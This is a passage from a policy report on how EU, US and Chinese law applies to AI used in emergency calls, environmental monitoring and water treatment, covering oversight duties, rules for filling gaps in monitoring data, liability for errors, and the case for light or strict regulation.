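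A bot that decides whether a caller on a non-emergency line needs an ambulance would probably be high-risk in the EU, because it sorts emergencies from other calls. A tool that only transcribes the call might qualify for an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, but the supplier must show that it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. That standard is closer to the 2024 US wording than to the principal-basis test.

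The EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, disregard their output and stop them. The supplier must also make the overseer aware of automation bias. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. These duties cover much of what reviewers need, but the Act does not set a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch.

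The EU AI Act mostly does not cover ordinary environmental monitoring. Its high-risk list does not include air quality sensors, flood forecasts or the choice of factories to inspect. Suppliers must report serious harm to the environment as a "serious incident" only if the system involved is already high-risk. A separate provision requires organisations to disclose that AI generated a text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, such as a flood alert, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. An emergency office therefore does not need to label an alert as AI-generated if an officer reviews and signs it.

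The high-risk duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus package. Under the version that Parliament and the member states' governments backed in spring 2026, the duties would begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as water supply and emergency calls, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. The delay depends on publication of the amendment in the EU's Official Journal, so operators should check the date there before relying on the delay. Fines for breaking the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, but each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined at all.

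### Rules on automated environmental data

Some of the strongest safeguards against a bad AI estimate are in older rules not written for AI. US power plants that report emissions under Part 75 of EPA's air regulations must fill gaps in their monitoring data by a fixed method. For sulphur dioxide, a plant whose monitor works at least 95% of the time can fill a short outage with the average of the hours before and after it. As outages become longer or more frequent, the plant must substitute higher values from its own records. If the monitor has worked less than 80% of the time, the plant must report the highest concentration it could emit.

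The required method can overstate pollution, but it gives the plant a reason to repair its monitor quickly. A generative model trained mostly on low-pollution hours would understate pollution during a long outage and weaken that incentive. A plant therefore can't replace the required method with such a model, even if the model has a lower average error.

To judge whether an area meets the PM2.5 standard, EPA normally calculates a daily mean from at least 18 measured hours, dividing by the number of hours available. A day with fewer than 18 hours still counts if its mean would exceed the standard even with every missing hour set to zero. But this rule can still miss a short plume. The day described earlier, with four smoky hours lost, would still pass as clean.

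The US Clean Air Act and Clean Water Act both make it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to knowingly tamper with a required monitor or make a false statement in a required report. An operator who reports a hallucinated value believing it is real hasn't knowingly made a false statement, but one who uses an LLM to invent plausible readings has no better defence than one who makes them up by hand.

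China has gone further in regulating monitoring data directly. Its Regulations on Ecological and Environmental Monitoring, in force since 1 January 2026, make companies responsible for the authenticity and accuracy of the monitoring data they must produce, and ban falsification. Under a 2023 interpretation by China's highest court and prosecutors, major polluters can face criminal charges if they falsify automatic monitoring data or interfere with the equipment while discharging certain pollutants, such as sulphur dioxide. Rules from 2022 have companies mark the hours when automatic equipment is faulty or under maintenance. These duties apply whatever software produced the data, so a company that filled a gap with a generative model and presented the result as a measurement would risk punishment for fabrication.

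### State laws and duties on waterworks

Some US states regulate public bodies or plant operators that use AI. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires operators of critical infrastructure that AI controls wholly or partly to write a risk management policy. They write it after deploying the system, which is late for a safeguard meant to prevent harm. Another Montana law of 2025 requires a responsible person to review state and local governments' AI decisions and recommendations that affect people's rights or privileges. In California, state agencies that use generative AI to communicate with people about government services must tell them so and explain how to reach a human. This helps residents who doubt a chatbot's answer, but it doesn't make the answer more accurate. California's SB 53 and similar laws instead regulate frontier developers, the companies that build the most powerful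 models.

Federal policy may limit what states can do. A December 2025 executive order, listed on the White House's *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* website, is meant to override state AI laws that conflict with national policy. The federal legislation it proposes would exempt states' own purchase and use of AI, so laws about state agencies appear less likely to be overridden than laws about private operators.

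Drinking water rules apply no matter how a plant chooses its settings. In US systems that disinfect surface water, the chlorine residual in water leaving the plant can't stay below 0.2 mg/L for more than four hours. In the earlier example, the LLM's recommended dose would have left exactly 0.2 mg/L, with no margin for error. The plant's own shutdown limit of 0.5 mg/L needs to be stricter than the legal limit so that staff have time to prevent a violation. US utilities that serve more than 3,300 people must also assess the risks to their systems, including automated ones, every five years.

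### Who answers for an error

People harmed by a missed warning will usually find it hard to sue the US government. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows negligence claims but excludes decisions that involve policy discretion. In *Brown v. United States* (1986), the families of lobstermen who drowned in a storm argued that the forecast was wrong because the government had failed to repair a weather buoy. They won at trial but lost on appeal. A 1928 law also protects the federal government from liability for much flood damage. An agency that skipped a mandatory test under M-25-21 might have a weaker defence, since it had no discretion to skip it, but it could argue that phrases such as "where feasible" gave it that discretion.

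A company that EPA penalises can challenge the decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn federal decisions that lack adequate reasons. To do so effectively, the company needs to know how AI affected the case, and Bergeson & Campbell asks what opportunity companies will have to understand and reproduce AI results. Residents near a polluting site that an AI ranking put at the bottom have much less recourse. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce. Residents can often sue the polluter instead, but only if they find out about the violation that the agency missed.

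The right to appeal protects people much better against false alarms than against missed warnings, because someone wrongly accused is notified and can appeal, but someone who should have been warned receives no decision to appeal.

The operator of a wastewater plant that exceeds its discharge limit is liable for civil penalties under the US Clean Water Act, even if it was not careless. It can't avoid that liability by blaming its AI, although it may recover money from the AI's supplier. Organisations also remain responsible for what their chatbots tell people. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. That case concerned a refund, and a court might treat a public emergency service differently.

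In the United States, an AI supplier's liability depends heavily on state law and on its contract, which often limits damages. The EU's new Product Liability Directive is clearer because it treats software, including AI, as a product and lets people claim for injury or property damage from a defect without proving negligence. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Victims must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but courts can presume these in some cases where the technology makes proof too difficult. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so national law still mostly governs claims over an organisation's careless use of AI.

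Federal employees who review a tool's output are generally immune from personal negligence suits over their official work, but they can still be disciplined. Before release, the agency should record who set the time allowed for review, who accepted the supplier's test results and who can stop the tool. An inquiry can then examine those people's decisions too, instead of blaming only a reviewer who had no time to check.

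### Voluntary guidance

The cyber agencies' advice to keep LLMs out of safety decisions in plants is not binding, and neither is the accord that six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of commitments to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, which the president called "self-policing". The accord covers companies' own models, so it creates no duty to check whether an emergency office uses them safely.

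Voluntary guidance becomes binding when somebody writes it into a contract, permit or law. For example, a county's contract for an alerting system could require the supplier to give notice of every model update, and let the county refuse payment if the supplier doesn't. Contracts may be the quickest route for local governments because they don't require a new statute. After an accident, a court may also treat voluntary guidance as evidence of what a careful operator would have done.

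### The case for light rules and for strict ones

Delay can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. At the detection rates in the earlier hazardous waste example, an agency that makes 1,000 inspections a year would find about 40 fewer severe violations if approval of the model took six months. EPA also lost nearly 23% of its staff in 2025, according to MeriTalk, so the old method may be getting worse in the meantime.

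EPA's chief information officer, Carter Farmer, argues that waiting for perfect accuracy would waste money and accomplish nothing, since people have never achieved it either. In FedScoop's *EPA piloting AI on ‘everything,’ but experts still needed for highest levels*, Farmer adds that staff who lack approved tools may turn to public ones. This concern is realistic, since some emergency managers draft alerts in personal chatbot accounts. If a rule makes approval take a year, staff could use just as much AI in the meantime, and the agency would have fewer records of that use.

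Supporters of stricter rules can still object that agencies decide for themselves which tools need safeguards. An agency that doesn't label a tool high-impact avoids having to assess it, and outsiders can't check the agency's reasons if it keeps them secret. Farmer advises that only experts in a subject should use AI for it, because AI "can be very convincingly wrong". That is a good reason to require evidence that the reviewer is an expert, which M-25-21 does only loosely.

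The two sides are closer than they seem, because high-impact status doesn't prohibit a tool, as both OPM and Anex-Ries point out. Much of the burden comes from applying the same procedure to every tool. A less burdensome rule would base the requirements on what happens when the AI is wrong. If someone is likely to notice an error before it does harm, as with a clumsy email draft, a short entry in the inventory is enough. If an error would keep a person from ever looking at the problem, as when software closes a complaint or fills in readings for a smoky hour, the agency should have to test for missed cases and publish the results, even if an official formally makes the decision. This rule would cover some tools that now escape the principal-basis test, but somebody outside the program office would need to check the agency's assessment of what an error would do.
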